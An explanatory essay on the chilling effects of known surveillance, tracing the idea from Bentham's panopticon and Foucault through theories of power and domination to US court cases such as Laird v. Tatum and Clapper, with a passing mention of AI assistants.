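# Chilling effects of known surveillance, from the panopticon to AI assistants

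## What a chilling effect is and when it amounts to power

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they fear what a watcher or an authority might do. Suppose a woman reads news of a bombing and wants to know what the group behind it believes. She starts typing the group's name into a search engine, but it occurs to her that somebody may keep a record of people who look up such things, and she closes the window. She goes without the answer even though the search was legal, no official had warned her against it, and quite possibly nobody would ever have looked at the record.

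Jeremy Bentham had something like this reaction in mind in the eighteenth century, when he planned a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking. Michel Foucault later took that prison as a model of modern power. American judges began to speak of a "chilling effect" during the Cold War. In June 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which let researchers compare behavior before and after a known date. The same questions now come up about the AI assistants people confide in. They include what the woman loses and what the watcher gains, since the watcher has changed what she does without doing anything.

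### Neighbouring ideas

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people, or of the traces they leave, by someone who can make use of the results. Much of it now runs without a human observer. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) uses "dataveillance" for the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, retention and analysis of digital traces. Surveillance can chill only if it is known, which here means that people believe observation is happening or could happen at any time, whether or not it is. A wiretap that nobody suspects therefore doesn't change what people say. A dummy camera over a shop door may affect customers for years because they believe it could be recording them.

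Deterrence occurs when people avoid a forbidden act because they expect a penalty. A chilling effect occurs when this avoidance spills over onto permitted acts. A roadside camera that reads number plates can do both, deterring one driver from speeding and leading another to stop going to the mosque further along the road.

Legal scholars have disagreed about what chilled people fear. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, contrasts two accounts. Frederick Schauer's classic 1978 account focuses on legal punishment, arguing that innocent people hold back because they do not trust an uncertain legal process to protect them. Daniel Solove widened the account to harms that involve no trial, such as being labelled a deviant, having embarrassing information leaked, or having a file end up with a fraudster. The person who does the harm need not be the watcher. Youn (2013) discusses a case in which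 petition signatories objected to a disclosure requirement because they feared harassment and retaliation by private citizens. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss, ostracism and violence alongside legal sanctions.

Self-censorship is the withholding of something one would otherwise have said, searched for or disclosed. This definition describes what the person does and leaves the cause open. In *Self-Censorship for Democrats* (2018), the political theorist Matthew Festenstein argues for a stricter definition, under which withholding counts only if the speaker had some real choice, if others could have expected the speech, and if a problematic relationship of power or influence explains the silence. That excludes a negotiator who hides a reserve price and a guest who keeps quiet about the cooking. But if self-censorship involves power by definition, researchers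 studying surveillance cannot first identify self-censorship and then ask whether the watcher has power. The wider definition keeps that question open. It also includes sensible caution, since, as Festic and colleagues point out, a person who discloses less online may be making a considered response to a real risk.

Substitution happens when someone moves an activity to a channel they believe nobody is watching, instead of giving it up. If the woman had used a private search engine to read about the group, it would have taken her a minute or two longer, but she would still have learned about it. Researchers do not always distinguish substitution from chilling. In their overview of earlier work, Festic and colleagues list a rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises privacy, as evidence of a chilling effect. The rise shows that people reacted to the news of surveillance,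 but not that they read less. A fall in traffic at a watched site is also ambiguous, because visitors may have stopped reading about a subject or started reading about it elsewhere.

### From belief to benefit

The claim that known surveillance gives the watcher power has four parts: people believe that someone is watching, they expect a consequence, they change their conduct, and the change serves the watcher. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Festic and colleagues test a model that covers most of this sequence. In it, everyday experience or media reports make surveillance salient, people's sense of surveillance grows, and they hold back from legitimate communication, but the model does not cover who gains.

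When surveillance stays secret, people don't believe they are being watched. The NSA's PRISM programme was running before it became public in June 2013, but people who had never heard of it had no reason to change their behaviour because of it.

People can know about a watcher and still not expect it to harm them. *Domination* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes up the political scientist Ian Shapiro's example of Joseph McCarthy, the anti-communist senator of the 1950s. McCarthy could interfere in the lives of Americans on the right as easily as on the left, but only those on the left had much reason to fear him. Penney also reports sceptics' view that years of life online have dulled people's concern about privacy, so any chill would fade quickly.

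Some people are afraid but carry on anyway. Penney describes a "privacy paradox" in which people who voice strong concerns about privacy in surveys often behave online as though they had none. Festic and colleagues cite a two-wave survey of 504 people in Hong Kong around the introduction of the national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, managed their privacy more carefully, and became more politically engaged. In an experiment with 500 Austrian students, most of them women, lessons about data collection and privacy had no significant effect on behaviour. Festic and colleagues also found rare cases of what they call a warming effect, in which a reminder of surveillance left people more comfortable about speaking. They suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by exercising that freedom.

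Finally, the change may not benefit the watcher. An intelligence agency gains nothing when a frightened man avoids looking up the symptoms of a disease, and the search company loses a chance to show him an advertisement. Substitution can leave the watcher worse off, because the people it most wants to see have moved out of view. Most empirical work concerns whether people change their conduct. Whether the change benefits anyone is a question about power, which political theorists have discussed largely without reference to surveillance.

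### Power that nobody uses

The best-known account of how an actor can prevail without acting comes from Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard. In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Friedrich (1937) retells a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office. Asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought this answer understated the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and because they guessed correctly, they avoided having to back down. Friedrich's gravest example is the approach of war in 1914. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, hesitated to declare Britain's position because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced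 that it was ready to fight beside France and Russia.

Under the rule of anticipated reactions, people adjust to what a powerful actor would do, so the actor need not do it. Friedrich stated it more cautiously, as a rule about evidence. If an observer can trace one or more reversals of a decision to a person or group, that person or group probably influenced the surrounding decisions too. For surveillance, the counterpart of the Venezuela dispute would be a known case of someone who suffered for a search or a remark. If a watcher has never acted on what it saw, no such evidence exists, and researchers must look for the adjustment itself, which consists of things people did not do.

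Friedrich's officials were responding to a power that the public had but rarely exercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a workplace example to illustrate the difference between having power and exercising it. A boss who can dismiss staff at will has never threatened you, but you have watched him dismiss others, so you do whatever he tells you. He has power over you even though he has exercised it only over them. Philosophers have hardly discussed how recent the dismissals must be for the obedience to last.

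Philip Pettit, the leading theorist of what philosophers call republican freedom, holds that one person dominates another by having an uncontrolled power to interfere in the other's choices. Domination in this sense requires neither actual interference nor obedience. The classic example, which Pettit described to the magazine Persuasion, is a Roman slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave may live well, but he is still unfree because he has a master.

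The historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to surveillance in an interview with Richard Marshall, which openDemocracy extended after the Snowden disclosures. Skinner argued that if someone has the power to read your emails, you have lost some liberty even if they never open one, because you depend on their goodwill. Knowing that they have this power makes things worse, because you cannot tell what, if anything, may happen to you, and so you are likely to keep quiet. In *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, Biały later suggested to Skinner that such "silent power" no longer belongs only to political institutions, now that so much of social life has become data.

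Domination therefore depends on what the watcher can do, while a chilling effect depends on what people believe, so either can occur without the other. An agency with a secret wiretap and no court to restrain it dominates people even if they talk as freely as ever. The owner of the dummy camera chills customers without being able to watch them. A measured fall in sensitive searches does not prove domination, and Skinner's complaint would stand even if studies found no fall.

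Critics object that Pettit's account would make domination so common that it was hardly worth complaining about, since any strong person could overpower a weaker one and any caregiver could harm the person in their care. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference. A less drastic repair is to count what someone can do without risking a penalty from the rest of society. This repair suits surveillance well. An agency that must get a warrant, and whose staff lose their jobs for idle browsing, has less of this power than an agency whose staff have only promised to behave. On Pettit's view, the promise does not reduce domination because only outside checks do. The theory is still disputed, and in *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers a critic who shares the ideal of having no other individual as master but ties it less closely to freedom.

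### Influence, power and leverage

The agency that might have seen the woman's search may not have wanted her to stop, and may even have preferred that she continue, since it collects searches. Her silence would then be a side effect, like the detour walkers make around a field with a bull in it. The bull affects where people walk, but we wouldn't say it has power over them, because power in the ordinary sense includes being able to get what one wants. On this reasoning, a watcher who neither intends nor steers a chill has influence but not power.

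Defenders of the wider view answer that people can hold power without knowing it. Festenstein gives the example of a clique whose members do not realise they are one but still exercise considerable power over outsiders. An agency, unlike a bull, can also change its policy. It keeps the record of a search, a new director may find a use for that record, and a person who holds back today may be responding reasonably to that possibility.

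The answer works against the objection only where the watcher really could act. An agency that can punish or expose the woman has power over her whether or not she closes the window, so the chill is not what gives it power. Where people hold back from a watcher who could do nothing to them, the objection stands, and the watcher has influence that rests on a mistake. Influence, in this usage, is any effect that an actor's presence or expected behaviour has on what others do. Power is the capacity to interfere in their choices at will, used or unused. (Friedrich drew the line elsewhere and treated influence as a form of power.)

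Leverage, which is more specific than either, is the ability to move other people's choices in a direction that serves one's own aims. Skinner gives a clear example unrelated to surveillance. A corporation is considering investing in a developing country whose labour or environmental laws it finds inconvenient. It makes no threat, but the government knows that the investment could go elsewhere and grants exemptions from those laws. Because the government anticipates the corporation's reaction, it makes a particular concession from which the corporation profits.

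Vagueness about which topics are dangerous spreads a chilling effect more widely but makes it hard to direct toward a particular aim. People who do not know which topics are dangerous avoid many of them, including some that the watcher would have liked them to discuss. A watcher who wants something in particular has to let people know which conduct is safe, and they must expect the watcher to notice whether they comply. Václav Havel's grocer in communist Czechoslovakia, for example, knows that he is expected to put the regime's slogans in his shop window.

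The contrast is less sharp if people respond to uncertainty by conforming. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that in uncertain situations people follow the relevant social norm, which sometimes means staying silent but more often means speaking and acting in ways that fit in. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, drew a similar conclusion from social psychology and added that people may conform without knowing it. If so, even a vague threat pushes people towards whatever they think their group approves of. A government that is content with prevailing opinion benefits from this without steering anyone. But the norm may work against a watcher who wants to change opinion or to get a particular vote or purchase.

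A chill and leverage also call for different evidence. A drop in sensitive reading after people learn of surveillance, with no matching rise elsewhere, would point to a chill. To establish leverage, a researcher would have to show that when the watcher's wishes change, people's conduct changes to match.

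## The panopticon from Bentham's plan to Foucault, 1787 to 1975

Jeremy Bentham designed a prison in which one keeper could direct the conduct of several hundred people, mostly without touching them. The idea came from his younger brother Samuel, an engineer who ran workshops for Prince Potemkin at Krichev, in what is now Belarus. *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon* (Steadman, 2012) explains that Samuel had to oversee untrained local labourers and may have worried just as much about the discipline of the craftsmen he had brought from Britain. While staying with him, Jeremy saw an advertisement in an English newspaper for a new house of correction. *Panopticon; or, The Inspection-House* (Bentham, 1995), a modern reprint of the 21 letters Jeremy wrote at Krichev in 1787, applies his brother's plan first to prisons, then to factories, madhouses, hospitals and schools.

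### The building

In Bentham's plan, a ring of cells surrounds a central room, which he called the inspector's lodge. In his worked example the building is 100 feet across and has 48 cells on each storey, so six storeys would hold 288 people. The partitions between cells extend a few feet beyond the cell fronts, which keeps the prisoners from seeing one another. Each cell has a large window in the outer wall and an open iron grating on the inner side. Daylight passes through the cell towards the lodge, so the inspector sees the prisoner against the light. At night, lamps with reflectors outside the lodge windows throw light into the cells.

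Bentham planned blinds for the lodge windows to hide the inspector, but light from the far side of the building would still have shown whether anyone was inside. He therefore divided the lodge into quarters with thin partitions. An open door in a partition would have let the light through again, so he split each partition in two and set the halves a door's width apart. He also planned a tin tube from every cell to the lodge, so that the inspector could whisper to one prisoner without the others hearing a raised voice and working out that he was busy elsewhere.

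A prisoner can therefore always see the lodge but can never tell whether anyone in it is watching him. Bentham's ideal was for every prisoner to be watched at every moment. Since no keeper could do that, the next best thing was for each prisoner to have constant reason to believe he was being watched, and no way to find out that he wasn't.

Bentham wanted the lodge occupied and each man under actual inspection for as much of the time as possible. If belief were all that mattered, he wrote, a building of almost any shape would do. He wanted real inspection partly because the inspector has to give instructions and know whether the discipline is working. He also thought prisoners would not go on believing they were watched unless they were. They would try small offences, then larger ones if nothing happened, and so learn to tell a loose inspection from a strict one. The round shape helped because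 an inspector could see half the cells without moving. Bentham also wanted the keeper's family to live in the lodge. With no street to look at, they would watch the prisoners for entertainment, and only the keeper would need to be paid.

### Punishments, visitors and a failed project

The keeper could punish prisoners. He could gag a prisoner who kept making noise. A man who refused to work got bad bread and water and had nobody to talk to all day, while a man who worked could earn meat and beer. Bentham would have preferred to give the keeper no power to beat anyone. If the keeper had to have that power, he was to record every punishment and its cause in a correction-book, and any punishment he left out would count as an unlawful injury.

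The keeper was to be a contractor who lived off the prisoners' labour, and Bentham did not trust him. He proposed to work out how many of 300 prisoners would ordinarily die in a year, say 15, and to pay the contractor £10 for each expected death. At the end of the year the contractor would hand back £10 for every prisoner who had actually died, so he would profit by keeping them alive. He would also have to publish his accounts on oath. Above all, relatives, magistrates and the merely curious could walk in. Bentham called these visitors "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", and from the lodge they could see in minutes how the keeper and his staff were treating people. On Pettit's view, which counts only outside checks, visitors would reduce the keeper's domination only if somebody could act on what they saw. Bentham partly provided for that, since a court could remove a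 contractor for proven misbehaviour.

According to The Fortnightly Review, Bentham asked his father and a friend to get the letters published, but both apparently felt that his "flying castle" needed more work. The letters appeared in 1791 with long postscripts that altered much of the design. William Pitt's government gave Bentham a contract, and he spent a good deal of his own money, but as Semple recounts in *Bentham's Prison* (1993), he tried for twenty years to build the prison and failed. Samuel succeeded with a school for naval craftsmen in St Petersburg, which was nearly finished in 1807. Its inspector sat in a counterweighted chair and could raise or lower himself to any floor without warning. The school burned down in 1818. Samuel's widow reported that its pupils were in great demand, though Steadman leaves open how much the architecture contributed.

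### The arithmetic of inspection

Bentham assumed that even the least educated prisoner would roughly calculate his chances. Suppose an inmate gains 10 units from an act of misconduct and loses 100 if the inspector sees it. The inspector watches one of 50 cells at a time, chosen at random, so the chance that he sees a given act is 0.02. The inmate's expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than the 10 he gains, so he has reason to misbehave. An inmate who believes the chance is 0.2 expects to lose 20 and obeys, even though the inspector watches no more than before.

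An inmate obeys when the penalty, multiplied by his estimate of the chance that he is being watched, exceeds what the misconduct is worth to him. If the misconduct is worth 10 and the penalty is 100, he obeys when his estimate is above 0.1. If he learns that the true chance is 0.02, he obeys only if the penalty exceeds 500, because 0.02 × 500 = 10.

The blinds do two separate jobs in this example, which the table sets out for a penalty of 100 and a penalty of 600.

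| What the inmate knows | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He can see where the inspector is looking | Obeys only while watched, 2% of the time | Obeys only while watched, 2% of the time |
| He cannot see, and knows the chance is 0.02 | Never obeys | Always obeys |
| He cannot see, and believes the chance is 0.2 | Always obeys | Always obeys |

If the inmate can see the inspector looking the other way, his risk at that moment is zero and no penalty will deter him. The blinds hide when the inspector is looking, so every act carries the same small risk, and a large enough penalty deters them all, even if the inmate knows exactly how often he is watched. A smaller penalty works only if the blinds lead him to overestimate the risk. If he knows the true rate, the blinds slightly weaken the keeper's control when the penalty is small, because the inmate no longer has a reason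 to behave even while the inspector is looking.

The example assumes that the inmate neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, and that the inspector recognises every offence he sees and always punishes it. It also understates how much the inspector could see in Bentham's building. One floor of the lodge served two storeys, or 96 cells, and he had half of them in view at once. If he noticed everything in view, the chance of detection would be 0.5 and the expected penalty 50, and the keeper would not need the inmate to be mistaken about the chance. The real chance would be lower, because nobody notices everything that happens in 48 cells.

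An act that takes a long time is riskier than a quick one. If it lasts through six turns of the inspector's attention, the chance that he sees it is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 0.11, just enough to deter it. Over fifty turns the chance is about 0.64. Bentham thought his prison could have thin walls for much this reason, since nobody would start digging through one with so little hope of finishing. But repeating a short offence fifty times brings fifty gains as well as fifty risks, so each offence is still worth committing unless the penalty rises with every conviction or the first conviction prevents any more.

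Learning can undo the keeper's advantage. Suppose an inmate thinks his chance of being caught is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02. His average estimate is 0.11, so he expects to lose 11, and he obeys. If he then breaks the rule twice by accident and nothing happens, his estimate should fall to about 0.09 by the ordinary rules of probability, and he now expects to gain by breaking the rule. An inmate who never slips doesn't find this out, because he can't learn from obeying what happens when someone disobeys. He could learn it from a neighbour if they could talk. Bentham defended the partitions as a barrier to conspiracy, but they also stop inmates from comparing what they have got away with.

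So far this is deterrence, because the acts are forbidden. A chilling effect appears when the inmate avoids a permitted act because he is unsure how the inspector will interpret it. Suppose the rules allow humming, which is worth 5 to him, but he thinks the inspector would mistake it for talking half the time. If he believes the chance of being watched is 0.2 and the penalty for talking is 100, his expected loss from humming is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. This is more than the 5 he gains, so he stops humming.

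Bentham was economical with punishment as well as surveillance. Safaei (2020), in *Foucault's Bentham*, discusses *The Rationale of Punishment*, which was compiled from Bentham's manuscripts and published in English in 1830. In it, Bentham treats the offender's pain as an expense and its effect on everyone else as the profit. He wrote that if hanging a dummy frightened people as much as hanging a man, it would be folly or cruelty ever to hang the man.

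### Foucault's argument

In the 1960s the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb complained that Bentham's biographers ignored the panopticon. That changed in 1975, when Michel Foucault published his history of punishment, *Discipline & Punish*, in French. Its chapter "Panopticism" begins in a town under quarantine for plague at the end of the seventeenth century (Foucault, 1995). An official locks each household in. Every day he calls the residents to their windows by name and asks about anyone who fails to appear, and his reports go to the magistrates. Towns had expelled lepers as a group, but they counted, sorted and recorded plague victims individually. Foucault regards the panopticon as a way to give people this kind of individual attention all the time, without an epidemic or a threat of death.

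Foucault argues that the inmate, who always has the tower in view, knows he can be seen but can never verify that anyone is looking. He therefore has to behave at every moment as if somebody were, which makes surveillance "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action". In Foucault's account, the inmate ends up doing the supervisor's work by applying the constraints of power to himself.

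It then hardly matters who sits in the tower. The director's family, a visitor, a servant or even a malicious child could do it, because the power comes from the arrangement of walls, light and sightlines. Friedrich's officials, by contrast, knew they were anticipating the reactions of a particular public and Parliament.

Foucault uses the word "discipline" for power that works by making people regulate their own conduct. In *Discipline & Punish* he insists that it is a technique and not an institution, so a school, an army, a hospital or a police force can use it. Besides surveillance, it includes timetables, drill and continuous record-keeping, and it makes people more useful as well as more docile. Military drill, for example, once served mainly to prevent looting and desertion, but armies came to use it to make soldiers more skilful and better coordinated. Discipline therefore differs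 greatly from a chilling effect, which only stops people from doing things they would otherwise have done.

Foucault also describes how any member of the public could enter Bentham's tower and inspect the inspectors, and he repeats Bentham's conclusion that this would keep the machine from becoming a tyranny. He is less reliable on force, writing that panoptic institutions could do without bars, chains and heavy locks. Bentham did give up chains, but his penitentiary kept its iron gratings, and its keeper could use the gag and a bread-and-water diet. Safaei also notes that Bentham attached enormous importance to punishment as a frightening public example, whereas Foucault holds that panoptic power makes the old ceremonies of punishment useless.

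### Fear of being caught and acceptance of the rule

An inmate who supervises himself may simply be calculating that the expected loss of 20 from misconduct outweighs the gain of 10. Or he may have come to think the misconduct is wrong, so that it is no longer worth 10 to him and he would refrain even with no chance of being seen. Bentham's reasoning about risk requires only the first kind of inmate. Foucault's description of people who carry the power relation inside themselves suggests the second, although much of what he says about the tower would be true of either.

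In a passage that Safaei quotes, Bentham distinguishes three ways punishment can keep an offender from offending again: it can make him physically unable to, reform him so that he no longer wants to, or intimidate him so that he still wants to but does not dare. Yet the surest test of reformation he could name for working men in his prison was an increase in the quantity and value of their work. A man who still hated work would also pass that test if he worked harder to get better food than bread and water.

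To tell calculated obedience from acceptance of the norm, a researcher could remove the watcher and make sure everybody knew. People who had been calculating would soon return to their old conduct, while those who had accepted the norm would keep following it. The researcher could also change the rule. If a keeper who used to punish talking begins to reward it, a calculating inmate will start talking the same day, but one who has come to find talking shameful will take longer.

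Neither test would give a clear result, because some people would suspect that the watcher's departure was a trick and others would carry on for a while out of habit. Bentham expected habit to make the master's presence in a school less frightening without making it less useful. Researchers would therefore need to follow people for months, look at what they do in places that nobody ever watched, and ask what they think of others who break the rule. Foucault's chapter contains no such evidence. It draws mainly on orders, regulations, architectural plans and official speeches, which record what the authorities hoped people would do. Whether people obey out of fear or because they accept the norm affects how long a chill should last, since fear ought to fade once they are convinced that the watcher has gone, while an accepted norm could last for years afterwards.

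### Real prisons and scattered records

The 1791 version of Bentham's prison put three or four men in each cell and moved the guards from the centre onto ring-shaped galleries. Steadman shows that the guards could stay hidden only until they had to intervene. To deal with trouble in a cell, a guard had to leave his gallery, find a staircase, cross a bridge and run around a balcony in full view of the prisoners. The prisoners could shout or signal through their barred fronts to a dozen neighbouring cells, and they could see cells on the opposite side. The galleries and a chapel blocked the view across the middle, so nobody could see everything from one place. The prisoners also surrounded the staff and could have trapped them by seizing the two entrances.

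Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois, built from 1916 to 1924, did better in one respect, because its architects left the middle of each round cell block empty except for a glazed guard post. But they overlooked that inmates could also see the guard. Paul Warren, a former inmate, said that "the cons know all the time where the screw [guard] is". Those inmates were in the first row of the table above, where the size of the penalty makes no difference. The planners wanted eight round blocks, but the builders finished only four, and the prison soon replaced three of those with long straight ones.

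Steadman counts barely a dozen truly panoptic prisons in two centuries, compared with some 300 on the radial plan of Pentonville, built in north London from 1840 to 1842. Pentonville's straight wings meet at a central hall, where staff watch the corridors and the warders. Each cell has a solid door with a peephole, so a warder can walk up unseen by the prisoner and look in. Pentonville achieved the one-way view Bentham wanted by giving up the continuous view into every cell. The plan's success is evidence against the round building but for surveillance that prisoners cannot verify, though repeated government orders for such prisons don't prove that inmates behaved better in them. The New Statesman adds that the real trouble in prisons has always been in the communal areas, where a view into the cells is little help.

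Foucault called the panopticon a diagram of power in its ideal form, which leaves out obstacles, resistance and friction. On that reading, a badly designed prison can't refute him. But whether people who feel watched comply depends largely on resistance and friction, so the diagram is not evidence that they do.

A different objection is that modern surveillance no longer resembles a tower. Haggerty and Ericson (2000), in *The surveillant assemblage*, argue that the panopticon and George Orwell's Big Brother have dominated the discussion and obscured some recent developments. They draw on the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari to describe how formerly separate surveillance systems are converging. The combined systems break a person down into streams of data and reassemble these into a "data double", which others can examine and act on. Such a system can affect people who have never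 heard of it. If a lender turns a man down because of records gathered from a dozen companies, the lender has exercised power over him. But the man has not disciplined himself, because he didn't know that anyone was keeping those records or what they ought to contain.

This objection limits where the model applies but does not refute it for people who know they are being watched. Boyne (2000) takes roughly this position, arguing that the concept needs some adjustment but is still necessary as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified case to compare with real ones. Galič and colleagues treat Bentham and Foucault as the first phase of surveillance theory and place Haggerty and Ericson in a second, post-panoptic phase. The word "panopticon" has also moved far from its original meaning. Safaei lists the "superpanopticon", the "ban-opticon", the "synopticon" and many other variants. The political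 scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use "panopticon effect" for the information a state gains from controlling a network hub, which need not change anyone's behavior.

### Four conditions for discipline

As an ideal type, the panopticon depends on people believing they may be watched, knowing the norm, finding the threat of sanction credible and being unable to escape easily. All four conditions are necessary while people comply only because they have weighed the consequences. Someone who has come to accept the norm may keep following it after the other conditions have lapsed.

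People's belief that they are being watched has to be maintained. At Stateville, the building's design let prisoners see the guard, and Bentham expected prisoners to discover a lax inspector by testing him. A watcher who rarely looks can sustain the belief for a time if people obey too consistently to test it, or if they cannot compare experiences.

People have to know the norm, because vague rules frighten them without guiding their behavior. If Bentham's prisoner knew only that the keeper disapproved of certain things, he might stop humming, praying aloud and pacing his cell, but he would not work any harder.

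A sanction can be credible without being severe, but people have to expect it to follow when the watcher sees something. Usually that means they have heard of it happening to somebody. This is a problem for Bentham's design, because the partitions that keep prisoners from learning how much goes unpunished also keep them from learning what does get punished. Bentham held that a punishment nobody knows about sets no example.

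The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because prison walls already keep inmates from leaving. Bentham recognized it when he asked what other employer could bring idle workers close to starvation without letting them go and work elsewhere. If an ordinary worker would lose 5 by quitting, his employer can't make him lose more than 5, so he gains from misconduct worth 10 to him even if he is certain to be caught. People usually lose even less by switching to a substitute, such as another search engine, than by quitting a job.

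## Courts and the first experiment before the Snowden disclosures

In 1972, three years before Foucault published *Discipline & Punish*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v. Tatum* on whether people could sue the Army for making them afraid to speak. Justice Felix Frankfurter had introduced the word "chill" for this effect on free speech in 1952. The Court developed the idea in McCarthy-era cases about laws against suspected communists, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

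In the cases that plaintiffs won, a government had demanded something of them, whereas the Army asked nothing of the people it watched. The state of Washington made its employees swear an oath so vague that a conscientious person could keep it only by avoiding anything that might break it, and the Court struck it down in 1964. The next year the Court struck down a rule that made people write to the Post Office before they could receive certain kinds of political literature. That rule came close to surveillance, since anyone who wrote in told the government what they wanted to read.

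### Laird v. Tatum

President Johnson sent troops into Detroit during the disorders of 1967, and he used them again after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Army Intelligence then began collecting information about political activity that might lead to disorder. Most of it came from the news media. Agents also went to public meetings and noted who spoke, roughly how many people came and whether there was trouble. The Army stored the reports in a computer data bank at Fort Holabird in Maryland.

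The plaintiffs alleged that the Army kept files on virtually every activist group in the country and sent undercover agents into some of them. They did not allege that it had taken any action against them. When the trial judge asked what they feared, their lawyer described the Army arriving at some future disorder with a list of troublemakers and putting people in military prisons. He also said they weren't sure what the Army had in mind, and that this uncertainty was what caused the chill.

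Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a five-to-four majority, accepted that a government can violate the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, without banning anything. But the plaintiffs in earlier cases had faced a regulation, a prohibition or a demand, while the plaintiffs in this case knew only that the Army was gathering information and feared that it might one day misuse it. Burger held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not a substitute for a specific present harm or a specific threat of future harm. This requirement is part of the doctrine of standing, under which federal courts hear cases only from people who have been injured or are in immediate danger of injury. Burger took no position on whether the Army should have been watching civilians.

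The plaintiffs' lawyer had also admitted to the trial court that his clients were obviously not "cowed and chilled", and said that they represented millions of less courageous Americans. Burger replied that people cannot sue over injuries to others. Even a better lawyer would have had trouble avoiding this problem, because suing the Army puts a person's name and politics on the public record. The people most frightened by surveillance are therefore the least likely to sue, and anyone bold enough to do so gives the court a reason to doubt that they are frightened.

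Justice William Douglas, dissenting, wanted to let people who were not intimidated speak in court for those who were, and argued that nobody should have to lose a job or a reputation before suing. He also cited a more concrete harm than fear, which Senator Sam Ervin had identified after holding hearings on the programme. Ervin had concluded that unverified gossip from Army reports was getting into the files of people who needed security clearances, which put their jobs at risk. Anyone who heard of such a case would have had a reason to avoid political activity. But the court record contained no evidence of how much lawful political activity people had given up.

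### Evidence about speech that never happened

Six years after *Laird*, Schauer (1978) argued in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* that people avoid lawful speech because they do not trust the courts to protect it. Legal scholars still start from this theory. No rule can prevent every mistaken verdict, so lawmakers must choose which kind to risk.

Suppose a newspaper has a true story that is worth 10 to it. If there is a 5% chance that a court will wrongly find the story libellous and award damages of 300, the expected loss is 15, so the paper drops the story. Then suppose the law changes so that the plaintiff must prove the paper knew the story was false. The chance of a mistaken verdict falls to 1% and the expected loss to 3, so the paper publishes. But the new rule also helps a dishonest paper, because its victims often won't be able to prove what the editor knew. Schauer accepted this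 because he thought deterring protected speech was worse than letting some unprotected speech go unpunished.

The argument depends on how editors estimate the risk and how many true stories they drop because of it. Schauer conceded that such assumptions about behaviour were probably unprovable. Leslie Kendrick, another legal scholar, later raised this problem as an objection to rules that make the outcome of a case depend on what the speaker knew or intended. Kendrick accepts that some laws chill speech, but doubts that the evidence is good enough to base precise rules on this concern. In the example, a court lacks the two numbers it would need: how many true stories the new rule saves and how many false ones it lets through.

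Schauer's theory also fits *Laird* poorly, because the Army was not enforcing a rule against the plaintiffs that a court might misapply. The plaintiffs feared for their reputations and jobs, which fits Daniel Solove's wider account of chilling better.

Solove also noted that nobody can know for certain what people would have said if the government had left them alone, and that the main evidence is often a person's own statement that surveillance deterred them from speaking. If courts took such statements at face value, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one.

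Researchers can partly get around this problem by comparing people who expect to be watched with similar people who don't. If the second group speaks more freely, its answers suggest what the first group would have said had it not expected to be watched.

### White and Zimbardo's experiment

Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist known for the Stanford Prison Experiment, tested the effects of surveillance in a 1975 experiment. Hacking With Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014) reproduces their summary. They asked participants for their opinions about marijuana and told some participants that their answers would be videotaped and the tape sent to the FBI. The researchers varied separately whether participants heard this threat and whether it was carried out, so the design could distinguish the effect of expecting surveillance from the effect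 of undergoing it.

The experiment tested two theories that make opposite predictions. Deindividuation is the loss or surrender of a sense of oneself as a distinct person. On this theory, people under surveillance try not to stand out, so they avoid giving opinions. Reactance is the unpleasant state people feel when they think someone is threatening one of their freedoms. It leads them to assert that freedom, so the theory predicts that people under surveillance will state their opinions more forcefully and attack whoever made the threat.

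White and Zimbardo concluded that surveillance inhibits speech but also leads to "increased disrespect for the government and society itself". Deindividuation theory predicts the inhibition, while the disrespect looks more like reactance. People may resent a watcher but keep quiet, and an authority that hears fewer complaints could then wrongly conclude that they consent.

The result is harder to interpret because the topic was marijuana. Expressing an opinion about the drug was lawful, but possessing it was a crime, so someone who spoke favorably of it on a tape bound for the FBI might reasonably have feared an investigation. Some of the inhibition may therefore have been ordinary caution about self-incrimination. The threat was also much more definite than the one in *Laird*, since people knew which agency would get the tape and what would be on it. Finally, a reaction to one threatened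 tape does not show how people behave after months of surveillance.

White and Zimbardo hoped that courts and legislatures would take such effects into account. Forty years later, *The Conforming Effect* still described both as divided over how much surveillance chills speech. One obstacle is that an experiment measures an average difference between groups, but a court applying *Laird* asks whether the particular plaintiffs have been harmed.

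### Clapper v. Amnesty International

The next group of plaintiffs to reach the Supreme Court had changed their behaviour and could describe how. In 2008 Congress had made it easier for the government to intercept the calls and emails of foreigners abroad, by no longer requiring it to identify each target to a special court or show that the target was probably the agent of a foreign power. Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers who talked to such foreigners sued on the day the law took effect. They reported avoiding some calls and emails and speaking in generalities in others, and they expected to have to travel to meet people in person. The conversations they gave up altogether were a chill, as distinct from substitution, such as travelling to hold the same conversation in person.

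The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), rejected the suit by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a future injury must be "certainly impending". He listed five things that would all have to happen:

- The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
- It would have to use the 2008 law instead of some other power.
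- The special court would have to approve.
- The interception would have to succeed.
- The plaintiffs would have to be on the line.

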